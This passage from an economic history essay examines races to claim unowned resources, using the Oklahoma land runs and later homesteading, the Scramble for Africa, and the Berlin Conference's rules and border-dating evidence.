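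Settlers claimed better land sooner. One additional unit on the study's index of land quality raised the rate of claiming by about 40%, so if settlers took 10% of the remaining average land in some period, they would take about 14% of the remaining land that was one unit better.

The districts also differed widely. By 1911 only 1.6% of the Unassigned Lands was still unclaimed, compared with 53% of sections in the Kickapoo district, which the government had opened by the same method in 1895.

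Allen and Leonard conclude that settlers dissipated potential rents by investing in speed. The results fit that conclusion but do not measure the waste, because patents do not record what anyone spent on horses, wagons or weeks at the border. A link between quality and timing could also arise without a race. If settlers arrived one at a time and in no hurry, each would still pick the best plot left. The best plots could also go first in the lottery, where winners chose their land in the order of the draw and speed gave no advantage.

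Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, modeled both land runs and lotteries and checked the model against evidence from Oklahoma. They found that participants lost "some, if not all" of the benefit of the free land through the costs of competing for it, and that the real costs of the runs and the lottery differed noticeably. If participants lost only some of the benefit, the runs were an untidy but useful way to distribute farms, but if they lost all of it, the settlers as a group would have been no worse off had the land stayed closed.

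### How many people raced

How close the loss came to total depends largely on how many people raced and went home with nothing. Traditional accounts describe enormous crowds, and Maguire and Wiederholt give about 50,000 as the generally accepted number for 1889. The district contained only about 11,800 quarter sections, so if most of the 50,000 had wanted farms, three out of four would have failed to get one.

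In a second study of the runs, Allen and Leonard used land patents, the agricultural census and the 1890 territorial census to check the size of the crowds. They find that traditional accounts greatly overstate the number of people who rushed for land. One reason is that early newspaper reports, when they mention a location, nearly always describe Guthrie, Oklahoma City or another townsite. One newspaper counted 38 companies trying to found a town at Guthrie on the first day. Somebody who saw ten thousand people in a tent city, all seeking small lots in town, could easily suppose that the whole prairie was as crowded.

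A rough calculation supports this. The 1890 census found 54,234 people in the Unassigned Lands. In Payne County, which includes part of the district, Maguire and Wiederholt count 6,872 people in 1,782 households, just under four per household. If that was typical, about 14,000 households lived in the district a year after the run. Many of those were in the towns, which leaves roughly one household for each quarter section. The census misses people who failed to get land and left before it was taken, so this calculation cannot rule out that there were many of them. But the figure of 50,000 for the run may be the later population, children included, mistaken for the number of people at the start.

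Land also remained unclaimed after the other runs. The Cheyenne and Arapaho opening made 3.5 million acres available. Settlers passed over about 2.8 million of them according to one account, and nearly 2 million according to another, with 25,000 people taking part. In *Late Homesteading*, Allen and Leonard count 85,361 homesteads in Oklahoma, 71,648 of them from after 1895, when the last run was over. Some of these are on land the government opened later, but the three largest runs had made room for roughly 70,000 homesteads, and fewer than 14,000 in all of Oklahoma date from 1895 or before.

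However, patents probably make settlement look slower than it was. A settler who staked a claim during a run and gave up two years later never received a patent, so the plot appears empty in the patent records until the next person came. Settlers could also pay cash to get their title early. HistoryNet reports that by about 1901 only 32 acres in Lincoln County were vacant, out of 1,163,000 acres in the Guthrie land district, and that the slightly larger Perry district had only 58 acres left. These figures are hard to reconcile with more than half of the nearby Kickapoo sections still being unclaimed ten years later. Perhaps the land offices treated a plot as taken once anyone had filed for it, whether or not that person stayed. The agricultural census avoids this problem because it counted working farms, and it also supports the smaller numbers.

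A smaller crowd wastes less money. If 50,000 people each spent $50 racing for 11,800 farms, they spent $2.5 million in total. If only 15,000 took part, they spent $750,000, and most of them got a farm.

Leftover land limits how much each winner wastes on the race only if someone could make a living on it. Suppose a good plot is worth $1,000 and a passable one $600, and there are enough passable plots for everyone. Nobody would spend more than $400 to arrive first, because a latecomer still gets a plot worth $600, so each winner keeps at least $600 of a good plot's value. But if the leftover land is too dry to farm and worth nothing, people might spend up to the full $1,000.

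The settlers also differed from one another, and theory suggests that such differences should preserve part of the rent. In Payne County, men living alone headed 21.6% of households, compared with 2.5% in the rural Midwest, where most of the settlers came from. A single man could move to Oklahoma more cheaply than a family of six. Otherwise the households resembled ordinary Midwestern ones, though with slightly fewer children. Maguire and Wiederholt suggest that the opening may have come too quickly for families to plan around it.

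Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that racing wasted all of the land's value in Oklahoma. People clearly raced for town lots and for the best farmland near the border, and they probably lost much of the value of those plots. Competition was much weaker over most of the area.

### Settling before the survey

A run is a good way to test whether people race for valuable land, but not whether they claim land before it is worth using. Congress and the President chose the date, and nobody could gain a valid claim before then, so the timing of the claims shows little about how early people would have come if they had been free to choose.

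The government may even have opened the Unassigned Lands late. The district had a railway and a finished survey, ranchers were already grazing livestock there, and the Boomers had wanted to farm it for ten years. If the land had been worth settling since about 1885, the run was a delayed rush to use it, and would look like anticipatory claiming only because so many people arrived on one afternoon.

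The districts that filled slowly are more informative. People apparently left many sections there unclaimed for years, even though a homestead cost only small fees and the land might gain value. The likely reason is that claimants had to live for five years on a plot that could not support a family, which was a lot to endure for what the land might be worth in 1920. If the law had required only a signature, someone would probably have claimed every acre in 1895.

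Settlement ahead of the survey gives a better test, because those settlers chose when to arrive. For much of the nineteenth century, people moved onto public land that the government had not yet measured or offered to anyone. The court in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. M'Cormick* explained that a qualified settler who improved unsurveyed land and intended to buy it had a prior right to it, which lasted until three months after the survey map reached the land office. Congress repealed this system in 1891 and required later homesteaders to settle on surveyed land. For settlers who came before the survey, unlike those in the Oklahoma data, a researcher could compare the date when each arrived with the date when farms in the area first covered their costs, and check whether the gap shrank after 1891.

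Elsewhere, early squatters formed claim clubs to keep land they had already occupied when the government planned to auction it. *Change in Private Property Institutions* describes these clubs as "rent-seeking organizations by design", because they worked to undermine competitive auctions whose revenue was supposed to pay for an army, infrastructure and schools. On this view, the clubs were less benign than California's mining camps. They were also much more successful than the Boomers, and the main difference seems to be that soldiers did not remove club members before they had built anything.

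### Settlers as a way to hold land

Congress kept homesteading for over seventy years, which is odd if it wasted so much. Allen proposed in 1991 that the government needed settlers to hold contested land. Allen and Leonard later developed this argument in *Why the Rush?* and extended it to legal challenges as well as military ones. The book also defines the frontier as wherever property rights are weak and ownership is still in doubt.

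The military version of this theory doesn't fit the dates of most homesteads well. Of the 1,271,372 homesteads that *Late Homesteading* counts in sixteen western states, 63% date from after 1895. By then the Confederacy had been gone for thirty years, no foreign power was threatening the West, and the wars with Native nations were over. The military version also fits the Unassigned Lands badly, since the army spent the 1880s keeping settlers out of them.

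Allen and Leonard argue that the later threat came from the courts. Before about 1870 the western tribes were strong enough to get treaties that left them large territories. As the balance of power shifted, the government took much of this land back by breaking or rewriting the treaties, as it did with the Kiowa. A court might one day rule that the government had acted illegally, and the tribe could then get the land back if it was still empty. But if settlers had filled it with farms, roads and towns, the court was likely to order compensation at most.

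To test this, they used an 1899 government compilation describing each transfer of tribal land. They classed a transfer as "ceded" if there was evidence of a voluntary exchange, and as "taken" if, for instance, the government acted alone, paid nothing or never ratified the treaty. They then matched the transfers with individual land patents. If the theory is right, homesteaders, who had to live on their plots, should be more common on taken land than buyers, who did not have to.

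After 1895, about 78% of the claims in the sample were homesteads and the rest were cash purchases. Claims on taken land were moderately more likely to be homesteads, by 8.4 percentage points after controlling for soil, terrain, distance to railways and several other factors. Homesteads on taken land were also about 31% more likely to date from after 1895. Neither immigration nor federal irrigation projects explained the pattern, although the result became smaller and only marginally significant when the study controlled for both at once. Allen and Leonard attribute the weaker result mainly to county boundaries that do not match between the data sets.

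The statistics show where homesteaders went, but are weaker evidence of what the government intended. Doubtful title lowers the value of land, and buyers had no reason to pay $1.25 an acre for land worth less. Homesteaders would then have ended up on taken land even if nobody in Washington had planned it. Allen and Leonard accept that this happened and argue that it suited the government.

The study's best evidence of intent is in the laws. Congress repeatedly rewrote the homestead rules between 1890 and 1916, reserving minerals and timber, but never dropped the requirement to live on the land. It even imposed that requirement on people who bought surplus land under the Dawes Act. After 1909, officials could choose which dry areas to open for double-sized homesteads, and in Montana 84% of the land they chose was taken land. The 84% figure would be more persuasive if the study also gave the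 share of all Montana land that was taken, which might not be much lower.

Later court decisions suggest that the strategy worked. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that a reservation might have shrunk in fact, even if not in law, where settlers had flooded in and the area had long since lost its Native character. In 2005 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a tribe was barred from "rekindling embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". Tribes have won some of these cases, so occupation did not always decide the outcome, but courts are less willing to undo a claim as more people build their lives on it.

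The government did not need a race to get the land occupied. The Kiowa land was about as legally doubtful as any in Oklahoma, and the government filled it by lottery. Settlers who won plots in the lottery had to live on them, just like those who had raced for theirs, and were just as hard to remove. So the state's interest in occupation can explain the residence rule and the hurry to open the land, but it does not justify what people spent on racing each other.

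On this reading, the government, rather than the homesteaders, was looking decades ahead. Many homesteaders took marginal farmland because it was free, and the government used their presence to secure territory it expected others to contest.

### How long the first division lasts

*Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* (Allen and Leonard, 2021) finds that homesteading still has a negative effect on how people use the land today, even though owners can sell to better farmers or combine small farms into larger ones. The paper uses land patents and modern satellite data to compare land homesteaded between 1862 and 1940 with land the government sold for cash in the same period. Differences in land quality, in the type of title and in the settlers themselves could not explain the effect. One possible explanation that Allen and Leonard tested is that homesteaders came so early that they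 ended up "in the way".

A working-paper version of Leonard and Allen's *Property Rights and Path Dependence* found significantly less economic activity on homesteaded plots, and lower incomes in counties with more homesteading. It also found lasting effects on plot size. That is surprising, because American public land was surveyed into squares that were relatively easy to trade.

Other frontier land shows a similar effect that fades. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* uses a checkerboard rule that made it nearly random which areas ended up with a few large owners. Concentrated ownership in the nineteenth century still lowers land values there by 4.5% and fixed capital, such as buildings, by 23%. These effects are 23% to 64% of their original size. In Georgia, where the state gave away land by lottery, original plot sizes influenced farm sizes for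 more than a century, but the influence had disappeared after about 150 years.

Markets seem to correct a poor first division, but they take several generations. They also correct only how people use the land. When a farm is sold, whoever holds the title receives the market price. The heirs of a settler who got 160 acres for a small fee in 1889 could sell the land at full value a century later, and the Creek and Seminole nations would receive nothing.

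## Diplomatic and trade records: why the partition of Africa accelerated

The European states that partitioned Africa had no authority above them, unlike the settlers in Oklahoma, where one government chose the opening dates and ran the courts that settled disputes. Each state could start claiming territory whenever it liked. They had traded on the African coast for centuries while ruling little of the interior. *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, 2018) reports that a handful of them then claimed most of the continent between 1884 and 1898.

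The Scramble for Africa may have accelerated because each claim prompted rival powers to make their own, but better guns or higher prices for African goods could also explain its timing. Diplomatic papers, parliamentary debates and trade statistics help distinguish these explanations.

### The order of moves

| Date | Move | Was it an answer to a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| 1879–1880 | France plans railways from Senegal to the Niger | No, or only in a general way |
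| 1882 | Britain occupies Egypt | Historians disagree |
| November 1882 | France ratifies a treaty for land on the Congo | Partly |
| April–July 1884 | Germany declares protectorates in South West Africa, Togo and Cameroon | Partly |
| July 1884 | A British consul arrives in Cameroon to claim it | Yes |
| 1886–1890 | Britain and Germany divide East Africa | Yes, for Britain |
| 1894 | Britain declares a protectorate over Uganda | Partly |
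| 1896–1898 | French and British expeditions converge on Fashoda | Mostly |

France moved first, and no particular British or German move explains why. Louis Faidherbe, governor of Senegal in the 1850s, wanted to link Senegal, Algeria and the towns of the middle Niger, but the plan was set aside in the 1860s because of wars in Mexico and Indochina. French officials revived it between 1876 and 1879, and two ministers, Charles de Freycinet and Jean Jauréguiberry, gave it state support. They expected rich markets inland and greatly overestimated how much gold was there. Many French politicians also wanted to restore national prestige after Prussia's victory in 1871, while the British Empire kept growing, but this kind of rivalry had existed for years.

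*Republicanism, Railway Imperialism, and the French Empire in Africa, 1879–1889* (2011) traces the plans of 1879 to an understanding between railway companies and the republican parties newly in power. The companies mainly wanted to build in territory that France already held, and supported expansion as a tactic. They took little risk. For the line from Dakar to Saint-Louis, the state supplied about 12.7 million francs of the starting capital and the company 5 million. The finance ministry objected that the company might earn less than it hoped but could not lose money. Because taxpayers were paying, these companies had a reason to hurry even without a competitor.

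Rivalry mattered more from the autumn of 1882. Within weeks of the British entering Cairo, French newspapers were urging parliament to ratify a treaty that the explorer Pierre de Brazza had brought back from the Congo. Navy ministry officials called the campaign blackmail, but parliament approved the treaty in November.

Historians have long disputed how much Egypt had to do with the rest of the Scramble. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher treated Egypt as central in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), probably the most influential book on the subject. On their account, British ministers cared little about African trade and wanted a safe route to India, which since 1869 had run through the Suez Canal. In 1875 the British government bought 45% of the canal company's shares, a day before the French government tried to, according to Gresham College's *Great Britain and the ‘Scramble for Africa’*.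 A nationalist revolt broke out in Egypt in 1881, and British ministers reluctantly sent troops the next year. France then looked for compensation elsewhere in Africa. Egypt still nominally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, and The Victorian Web quotes the book's view that "the danger of a general Ottoman collapse set off the partition of Africa".

Hopkins argues in *The Victorians and Africa* (1986) that the causes of Britain's 1882 occupation of Egypt lay in Britain, and that the occupation did not set off the scramble for West or East Africa. The dates support him on West Africa, since the French had decided by 1879 to advance there. But they had not advanced very far when the occupation began, and it could still have made them more determined.

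Germany joined the partition in 1884. Chancellor Bismarck had long regarded colonies as a waste of money, and historians still argue about why he changed his mind. Hamburg and Bremen merchants wanted protection, an election was coming, and a quarrel with Britain suited his policy towards France. He had also asked the British government whether it claimed the coast of what is now Namibia and waited months for a clear answer.

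Cameroon provides better evidence of preemption. The Duala kings on the coast had been asking for British protection for about five years, and the British government had done nothing. Then ministers began to fear that France would annex the area and shut out British traders, so they sent a consul, Edward Hewett, to make treaties. He arrived five days after a German envoy had raised his country's flag. The coast was no more valuable in 1884 than when the kings first wrote. Britain changed its policy because it expected France to claim the coast.

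In East Africa, the German adventurer Carl Peters collected treaties late in 1884, and Bismarck gave them official backing early the next year. Britain then negotiated with Germany, and in 1886 and 1890 the two governments divided the region into spheres of influence, areas that each agreed to leave to the other. Lord Salisbury was Britain's prime minister for most of this period. According to a later account by Herbert Paul, a Liberal member of parliament, Salisbury said the spheres were created because he feared that "some obscure quarrel in some unknown corner of Africa" might start a European war.

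### Uganda and the claims of posterity

Uganda was in the British sphere. The chartered company that represented Britain there could not afford to stay and was preparing to leave in 1892. The Liberal government that took office that summer had to decide whether to replace it. William Gladstone, the prime minister, was reluctant, but Lord Rosebery, his foreign secretary, wanted Britain to stay.

On 1 March 1893 Rosebery told an audience of imperial enthusiasts that the empire would be large enough, as people said, if the world were elastic, but "it is not elastic". Britain was therefore "pegging out claims for the future". He argued that its present needs mattered less than "what we shall want in the future". He said other countries would be developed "either by ourselves or some other nation", and he wanted the world to take on an Anglo-Saxon character as far as possible.

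Rosebery made an unusually clear case for anticipatory claiming. He argued that the supply of land was fixed, demand would grow, and someone else would take what Britain left. He did not mention Uganda in the passage, but Arthur Balfour, who led the opposition in the House of Commons, asked whether anyone could name another part of the world where Britain was pegging out claims.

The speech survives in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, because Henry Labouchere, from the radical wing of Rosebery's own party, read it out on 20 March to attack it. He said that in six years Britain had pegged out, or "jumped", African claims larger than all of Europe, and that only 100 or 200 real settlers lived on them. Europeans could not live in Uganda's climate, he said, so posterity would have no use for it. He wished the Germans had got it. "Perhaps their object was to prevent others going there",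 he added.

Judging by the figures in the debate, Uganda seemed far from profitable. It was three months' walk from the coast. Labouchere estimated that a railway would cost about £3 million, plus a subsidy of £300,000 a year, to carry enough trade for half a dozen trains annually. Gladstone called £3 million "a most moderate estimate", and the line eventually cost more than £5 million. George Wyndham, who wanted to keep Uganda, conceded that it had no products to exchange for British goods at the time, but he expected trade to follow because the soil was fertile and the population was growing.

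In *The Rise of Our East African Empire* (1893), Frederick Lugard, the officer who had established the company in Uganda, gave a commercial reason for hurrying. He quoted the London and Liverpool chambers of commerce, which wanted new markets because of "the hostile tariffs with which British manufacturers are being everywhere confronted". Other chambers told the government that it must either give up free trade or keep adding territory. Lugard blamed the Scramble on commercial rivalry over "the only remaining fields for industrial enterprise and expansion".

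Tariffs explain why a trading nation might want land it had no plans to use. A Manchester cotton merchant would lose little when Germany took a territory if foreigners could still trade there on equal terms, but he would lose the whole market if Germany shut him out. France was returning to protection in its colonies, a change that *The Protectionist Revival in French Colonial Trade* (Newbury, 1968) examines in Senegal. Jules Ferry, the prime minister most closely associated with French expansion, compared protectionism to a steam boiler that needed colonies as a safety valve.

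The fear of high tariffs was probably exaggerated. Frankema and colleagues report that colonial governments in Africa mostly charged import duties of 5 to 10%, chiefly to raise revenue. But a minister in 1893 couldn't have known that, and governments decide whether to claim territory before their rivals based on what they expect.

A simpler process was also at work in Uganda, where each small step created a reason for the next. The government said it had sent Sir Gerald Portal only to report on the country. Samuel Storey, another radical, answered that once an armed party responsible to the government was there, Britain would have to stay. Supporters of the mission said that withdrawal would bring massacres and break promises the company had made. Salisbury's government had approved 83 of the company's treaties. In 1894, as Hansard records, ministers asked parliament for £50,000 for Uganda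 and the neighbouring districts, and the protectorate followed.

Germany gave up any claim to Uganda in 1890, three years before Rosebery's speech. Fear of losing Uganda to Germany therefore cannot fully explain why Britain stayed, unless ministers doubted that Britain could keep a sphere of influence it did not occupy. The Spectator raised this doubt when it reported the speech, pointing out that under Australian mining law a man who pegs out a claim must work it or see someone else "jump" it.

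### The Upper Nile

Rosebery regarded Uganda as the key to the Nile basin. Robinson and Gallagher saw British policy on the Upper Nile as almost purely preemptive. In their account, Britain acted because it feared that another power could use the land to force it out of Egypt and away from the Suez Canal, not because it wanted the land for itself.

French planners had similar thoughts about Britain. In March 1894 the explorer Parfait-Louis Monteil wrote that France needed to keep the English out of the area. A small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand set out in 1896 and reached Fashoda, a ruined fort on the White Nile, in July 1898. Herbert Kitchener arrived with a much larger British and Egyptian force in September. After a crisis that could have led to war, France withdrew. Neither government had any immediate use for Fashoda, so the expeditions are difficult to explain without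 the rivalry between the two countries. History Today's *Bizerta to the Bight* says that Kitchener retook the Sudan "if only to keep the French out".

Britain also wanted control of the Nile for irrigation. Tvedt, in a study of British policy on the river, argues that historians who rely on diplomatic papers have overlooked the engineers. In 1890, 18 British officials worked in Egypt's public works department and only four in its financial department. Egyptian farming depended on the Nile's summer flow, and British officials in Cairo were planning reservoirs and dams to increase it. These plans gave Britain a reason to control the upper river even without French competition.

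Tvedt's evidence also weakens the claim, made in several histories, that a French engineer's lecture frightened the British. In January 1893, Victor Prompt suggested in Cairo that a dam on the Upper Nile could ruin Egypt by holding back the water or releasing it all at once. William Willcocks, a leading British irrigation expert, dismissed Prompt's findings as those of a layman. British politicians therefore had expert advice that Prompt was wrong, though they may still have believed him.

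### Trade and the price boom

Hopkins offered an economic explanation of the Scramble in 1973. As the Atlantic slave trade ended, West Africans exported more palm oil, groundnuts and gum to European industry. He argued that when palm oil prices fell after the 1860s, African states fought over the shrinking revenue and raised tolls on trade, and that European merchants then wanted their governments to step in. Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen replied that external trade was too small a part of the local economy to have caused these wars.

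Frankema and colleagues built a dataset of more than 50 African exports from 1808 to 1939, using British and French trade records and, where possible, prices at African ports. From this they calculated the terms of trade, the price of a region's exports divided by the price of its imports. If a tonne of groundnuts bought ten bolts of cloth in one year and twenty in another, the terms of trade doubled.

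West Africa's terms of trade rose by about 1.9% a year from 1835 to 1885, more than doubling. Palm oil became cheaper relative to imports, as Hopkins thought, but gum and groundnut prices kept rising until the mid-1880s. Britain mostly bought palm oil, and France mostly bought gum and groundnuts. So a trade crisis might help explain British policy around Lagos, but it does not fit the French advance from Senegal.

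West African trade also mattered far more to France. The table gives West Africa's share of the exports of each country's colonies, leaving out British dominions such as Canada:

| | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| French colonies | 13.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 7.6% |

Frankema and colleagues conclude that this trade made French expansion politically defensible, but they accept that prestige, religion, European tensions and African politics also played a part. They acknowledge that nobody can formally test what France would have done without the boom.

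The timing is less convincing than the difference between the two countries. France made its decision in the late 1870s, and its West African share was lower in that decade than in the 1860s. Prices of gum and groundnuts had briefly collapsed in 1877. The high figure of 15.4% comes from the 1880s, when the advance had already begun. A fifty-year boom also cannot explain by itself why so many governments moved within five years.

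*Globalization and the Rationality of Colonial Expansion* (2022), a longer reply in the essay collection *British Imperialism and Globalization*, uses the same database but looks more closely at individual British and French initiatives to weigh market forces against politics and ideology. It notes that Frankema and colleagues accept the established view that France started the Scramble. Their argument depends heavily on this view. If France did not prompt the other powers to act, the value of groundnuts to France explains little beyond the conquest of Senegal's hinterland.

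West Africa's terms of trade peaked in the mid-1880s, so anyone who claimed territory there because they expected prices to keep rising did so at the top of the market. The boom ended almost as soon as the claims were made, and by 1939 the terms of trade had lost everything they had gained since the early 1800s.

### Cheaper conquest

Conquest was also becoming cheaper. Quinine reduced deaths from malaria, steamships and the telegraph made distant campaigns easier to supply and direct, and gunboats and the Maxim gun gave small European forces an enormous advantage. Frankema and colleagues think falling costs and rising trade narrowed the gap between what a colony cost and what it might earn. They give no figures for the costs, though, and note that cheaper conquest made the Scramble feasible but not necessarily desirable.

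Cheaper conquest is the best candidate for a common cause, because every European power could buy the same medicine and guns. It is also more compatible with preemption than it seems. In the earlier example of a plot that costs 100 to settle, a sole owner would wait until year 53.6 and racers would arrive in year 23.1. If the cost falls to 50, the sole owner would settle in year 30.5 and the racers immediately. The lower cost brings both dates forward, but competition causes the thirty-year gap between them. Cheaper conquest can therefore explain why Europeans entered the interior in the 1880s instead of the 1830s, while rivalry explains why they claimed so much land that they could not yet use.

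### Local agents and the slave trade

Colonial agents in Africa often went further than their governments wanted. History Today describes Lugard as forcing Uganda on a reluctant government. An officer who had signed a treaty or started a war could leave ministers to choose between supporting him and making a humiliating retreat.

African rulers had their own reasons for dealing with Europeans. In June 1892 Mwanga, the king of Buganda, the main kingdom in Uganda, wrote to Queen Victoria asking her not to recall the company and warning that war was sure to follow if she did. Supporters of the occupation quoted the letter as proof that the British were welcome. But critics accused Lugard of forcing Mwanga to sign his treaty at bayonet point, so it is hard to tell how freely the king wrote.

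Britain also had a long-standing policy against the slave trade in East Africa, and in 1873 it forced the sultan of Zanzibar to ban the trade by sea. By one very rough estimate, traders took 1.6 million enslaved people out of East and Central Africa during the century, and about half of them remained on the coast. The Brussels Act of 1890 committed the European powers to further action, and Wyndham argued that this obliged Britain to build the railway and govern the country. Paul thought ending the navy's ineffective anti-slavery patrols would recover much of the cost. Labouchere complained that campaigners used "Christianity, slavery, and commerce" as cover for annexation. Some surely did, but Britain had been acting against the trade long before any other power wanted Uganda.

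### Whether the colonies paid

If the racing model applied fully, the claimants as a group should have gained about nothing. The evidence roughly fits this prediction for governments, but not for everyone involved.

In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback examined the accounts of several hundred companies and found that British investments in the empire earned more than investments at home until about the mid-1880s, and less afterwards. British taxpayers paid much of the cost of defending the empire, while the profits went mainly to wealthy investors. Only a small part of this investment was in the African territories that Britain claimed during the Scramble, so the results are indirect evidence about whether those territories were profitable.

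French West Africa cost French taxpayers little. Elise Huillery estimated in *The Black Man's Burden* (2014) that it took about 0.29% of French public spending, most of it for the military and central administration. One reason the cost was so low was that France supplied only about 2% of the colony's public revenue, while Africans paid nearly all the rest. Much of what they paid went to the salaries of French officials.

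Trade grew after the conquest. In British West Africa, the quantity of imports that exports could buy rose by about 5.5% a year from 1885 to 1929, compared with 4.7% in the three decades before. In French West Africa, growth fell from 5% to 2%. In both regions, all the growth came from larger volumes, which new railways made possible, often with forced labour. These figures measure sales, not rent, and a large share of the sales revenue covered the costs of production and transport.

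In the short run, the French campaigns damaged the trade they were supposed to secure. Exports from French West Africa fell sharply during the Scramble, mainly because volumes declined. The railway from Senegal to the Niger, originally estimated to cost up to 54 million francs, took another twenty years to finish, and by then its main purpose was to serve the colonial administration.

In East Africa, exports took longer still to grow. Cotton, coffee and other export crops did not expand much until after 1900, when railways could carry them. Uganda was therefore claimed at least ten years before it had any prospect of covering its costs, which supports the hypothesis that claims come before use is profitable.

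### What ministers' papers can prove

Rosebery was speaking to people who wanted a larger empire, and Lugard was defending his own work, so both had reasons to stress scarcity and foreign competition whether or not these worried them. Private letters are better evidence, though they can have the same bias.

Governments' actions are harder to dismiss as evidence. Britain ignored the Duala kings until it expected France to annex their coast, which is close to an experiment in which only the threat from a rival changed. Uganda is more mixed evidence, because Britain stayed after its agreement with Germany had removed the nearest competitor. In 1879 France acted with no immediate competitor. The documents therefore strongly support preemption as an explanation for some steps, but hardly support it for the first, the French action of 1879.

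The papers also show that a government may have no single motive. Salisbury wanted to avoid a war and was willing to divide territory to do it, so a reliable agreement could satisfy him. Gladstone might have been content to leave Uganda alone, but Rosebery wanted as much of the world as possible to be Anglo-Saxon, and no promise from Germany would have changed that. Salisbury and Rosebery ran British foreign policy within a year of each other, but Salisbury's preferences were closer to those in a stag hunt and Rosebery's to those in a prisoner's dilemma.

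Even insincere appeals to rivalry are evidence that ministers thought parliament and the public would believe them. Labouchere thought Uganda was worthless, but he expected to lose the vote because nearly all of the opposition and much of his own party would support the money. A politician who privately didn't care about the Germans or the French could still get a territory by warning that they were about to take it.

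## Legal texts and border data: what the Berlin Conference changed

Early in the Scramble, the claimants met in Berlin to agree on some rules. Bismarck hosted the conference from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. Fourteen states took part, including the United States, the Ottoman Empire and several with no colonies in Africa, such as Denmark and Austria-Hungary. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, nobody consulted African representatives.

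The immediate problem was the mouth of the Congo River, which France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium all wanted. Leopold was acting for himself through a private association, not for the Belgian state. The other governments worried that claims were multiplying fast enough to start a war in Europe.

### What the General Act required

The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* is mostly about trade. It set up a free-trade zone covering the Congo basin and a wide area stretching east to the Indian Ocean. The signatories promised to charge no import duties there, with a review after twenty years, and to grant no trading monopolies. They also opened the Congo and the Niger to merchant ships of every nation. If a serious dispute arose over the free-trade zone, they had to try mediation before going to war.

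The free-trade zone should have weakened one motive for claiming land early, the fear that a rival would shut out foreign goods with tariffs. Uganda lay inside the zone, so Germany had already promised to let British goods in if it ever governed the country. Yet in 1893 Lugard gave hostile tariffs as a reason to hurry. Either he and the chambers of commerce didn't trust such promises, or they kept making the argument because it was useful.

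Only two of the 38 articles deal with how to claim territory. Article 34 required a power that took new land "on the coasts of the African continent", or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35, the rule of effective occupation, required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade.

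Article 35 sets a weaker condition for holding land than the five years of residence required of homesteaders. It sets no deadline and no minimum number of officials, names nobody to judge whether a power has done enough, and includes no penalty for failing to do so. It also doesn't mention protectorates, so a government could argue that a protectorate required only a letter to the other powers. Above all, neither Article 34 nor Article 35 applies to the interior, where most of the unclaimed land lay.

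### When the borders appeared

The Berlin Conference dealt with territory only in the Congo region. France, Portugal and Leopold's association settled their boundaries near the mouth of the Congo River in agreements outside the formal proceedings, and governments later revised most of the Congo's first borders. Many people still believe that the delegates drew the map of Africa. Even Alden Young, a historian at Yale, describes the borders as "hastily drawn" at the conference in an essay on *The Surprising Durability Of Africa's Colonial Borders*.

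Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, dated all 107 borders between neighbouring territories on the colonial map of about 1960. For each one they recorded when governments first agreed on an outline and when they last made a major change, such as transferring a district or replacing a straight line with a river. They also measured how much land Europeans claimed on historical maps from three dates:

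| | 1887 | 1895 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land within 300 km of the coast that Europeans claimed | 56% | 83% | not given |
| Land farther inland that Europeans claimed | 22% | 58% | 90% |
| Borders that existed in some form | 31% | 55% | 70% |
| Borders in their final form | 7% | 25% | 36% |

Half of the borders existed in some form by 1891, six years after the conference, and half had reached their final form by 1908. In another dataset, by Hein Goemans and Kenneth Schultz, the medians are later, at 1899 and 1912, partly because the first treaty between two powers does not always count as creating a border. In both datasets, governments agreed on most borders well after the conference ended.

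### Did the rules slow the race or speed it up?

Craven notes in *Between law and history* that the conference is prominent in legal accounts of the nineteenth century, while historians have often doubted that it mattered. Some hold that it helped the claimants keep the peace among themselves without slowing the race for territory, and others that it made the race faster. The German Federal Foreign Office takes the latter view, saying that colonial powers pushed from the coast deep into the continent to establish real authority because raising a flag was no longer enough to claim territory.

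The British treaty counts seem to support the second view more than the French counts do. Paine and colleagues count an average of 0.9 treaties a year between British agents and African rulers from 1808 to 1883 (about 70 in total), and 59 a year from 1884 to 1893 (about 590). The French figures show a much smaller change, with 118 treaties between 1819 and 1880 and at least 126 afterwards.

But the British surge began too early for the General Act to have caused all of it. In the appendix to *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine and colleagues point out that Britain hurried to collect treaties along the Niger before the conference, and that Germany claimed territory in several parts of Africa in 1884, both to strengthen their negotiating positions. The prospect of the conference gave governments a reason to make more claims before it began. Anyone planning a conference on unclaimed resources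 would have to consider this effect of advance notice.

The timing of military expeditions fits the second view badly. If the powers had believed that they would lose any territory they did not govern, soldiers and officials should have followed soon after the treaties. France signed a treaty with the West African state of Futa Jalon in 1881 and used it to win Portugal's recognition of a French protectorate there, but did not defeat the state militarily until 1896. Britain obtained a treaty with the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state in what is now northern Nigeria, in 1885. France accepted Britain's claim in 1890, but British troops did not conquer Sokoto until 1903.

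The powers also claimed the interior very quickly, although Article 35 did not apply there. They may have expected it to be extended inland. *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* describes how Colombia's minister in Washington visited his Mexican counterpart in September 1885, alarmed by a clash between Germany and Spain over the Caroline Islands in the Pacific, which he saw as a consequence of the conference. If a Colombian diplomat thought a rule about African coasts might be applied in the Pacific, colonial officials could well have thought it would be applied on the upper Niger.

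The text of the General Act probably changed little, but the rule that the powers followed in practice rewarded speed. They treated a signed treaty with an African ruler as good evidence of a claim, even if the claimant had no one there to govern. Treaties were cheap compared with occupation, and the first power to get one had an advantage. As the theory of claiming by signature predicts, agents rushed to sign, and in many places governments put off the expensive work of ruling for years.

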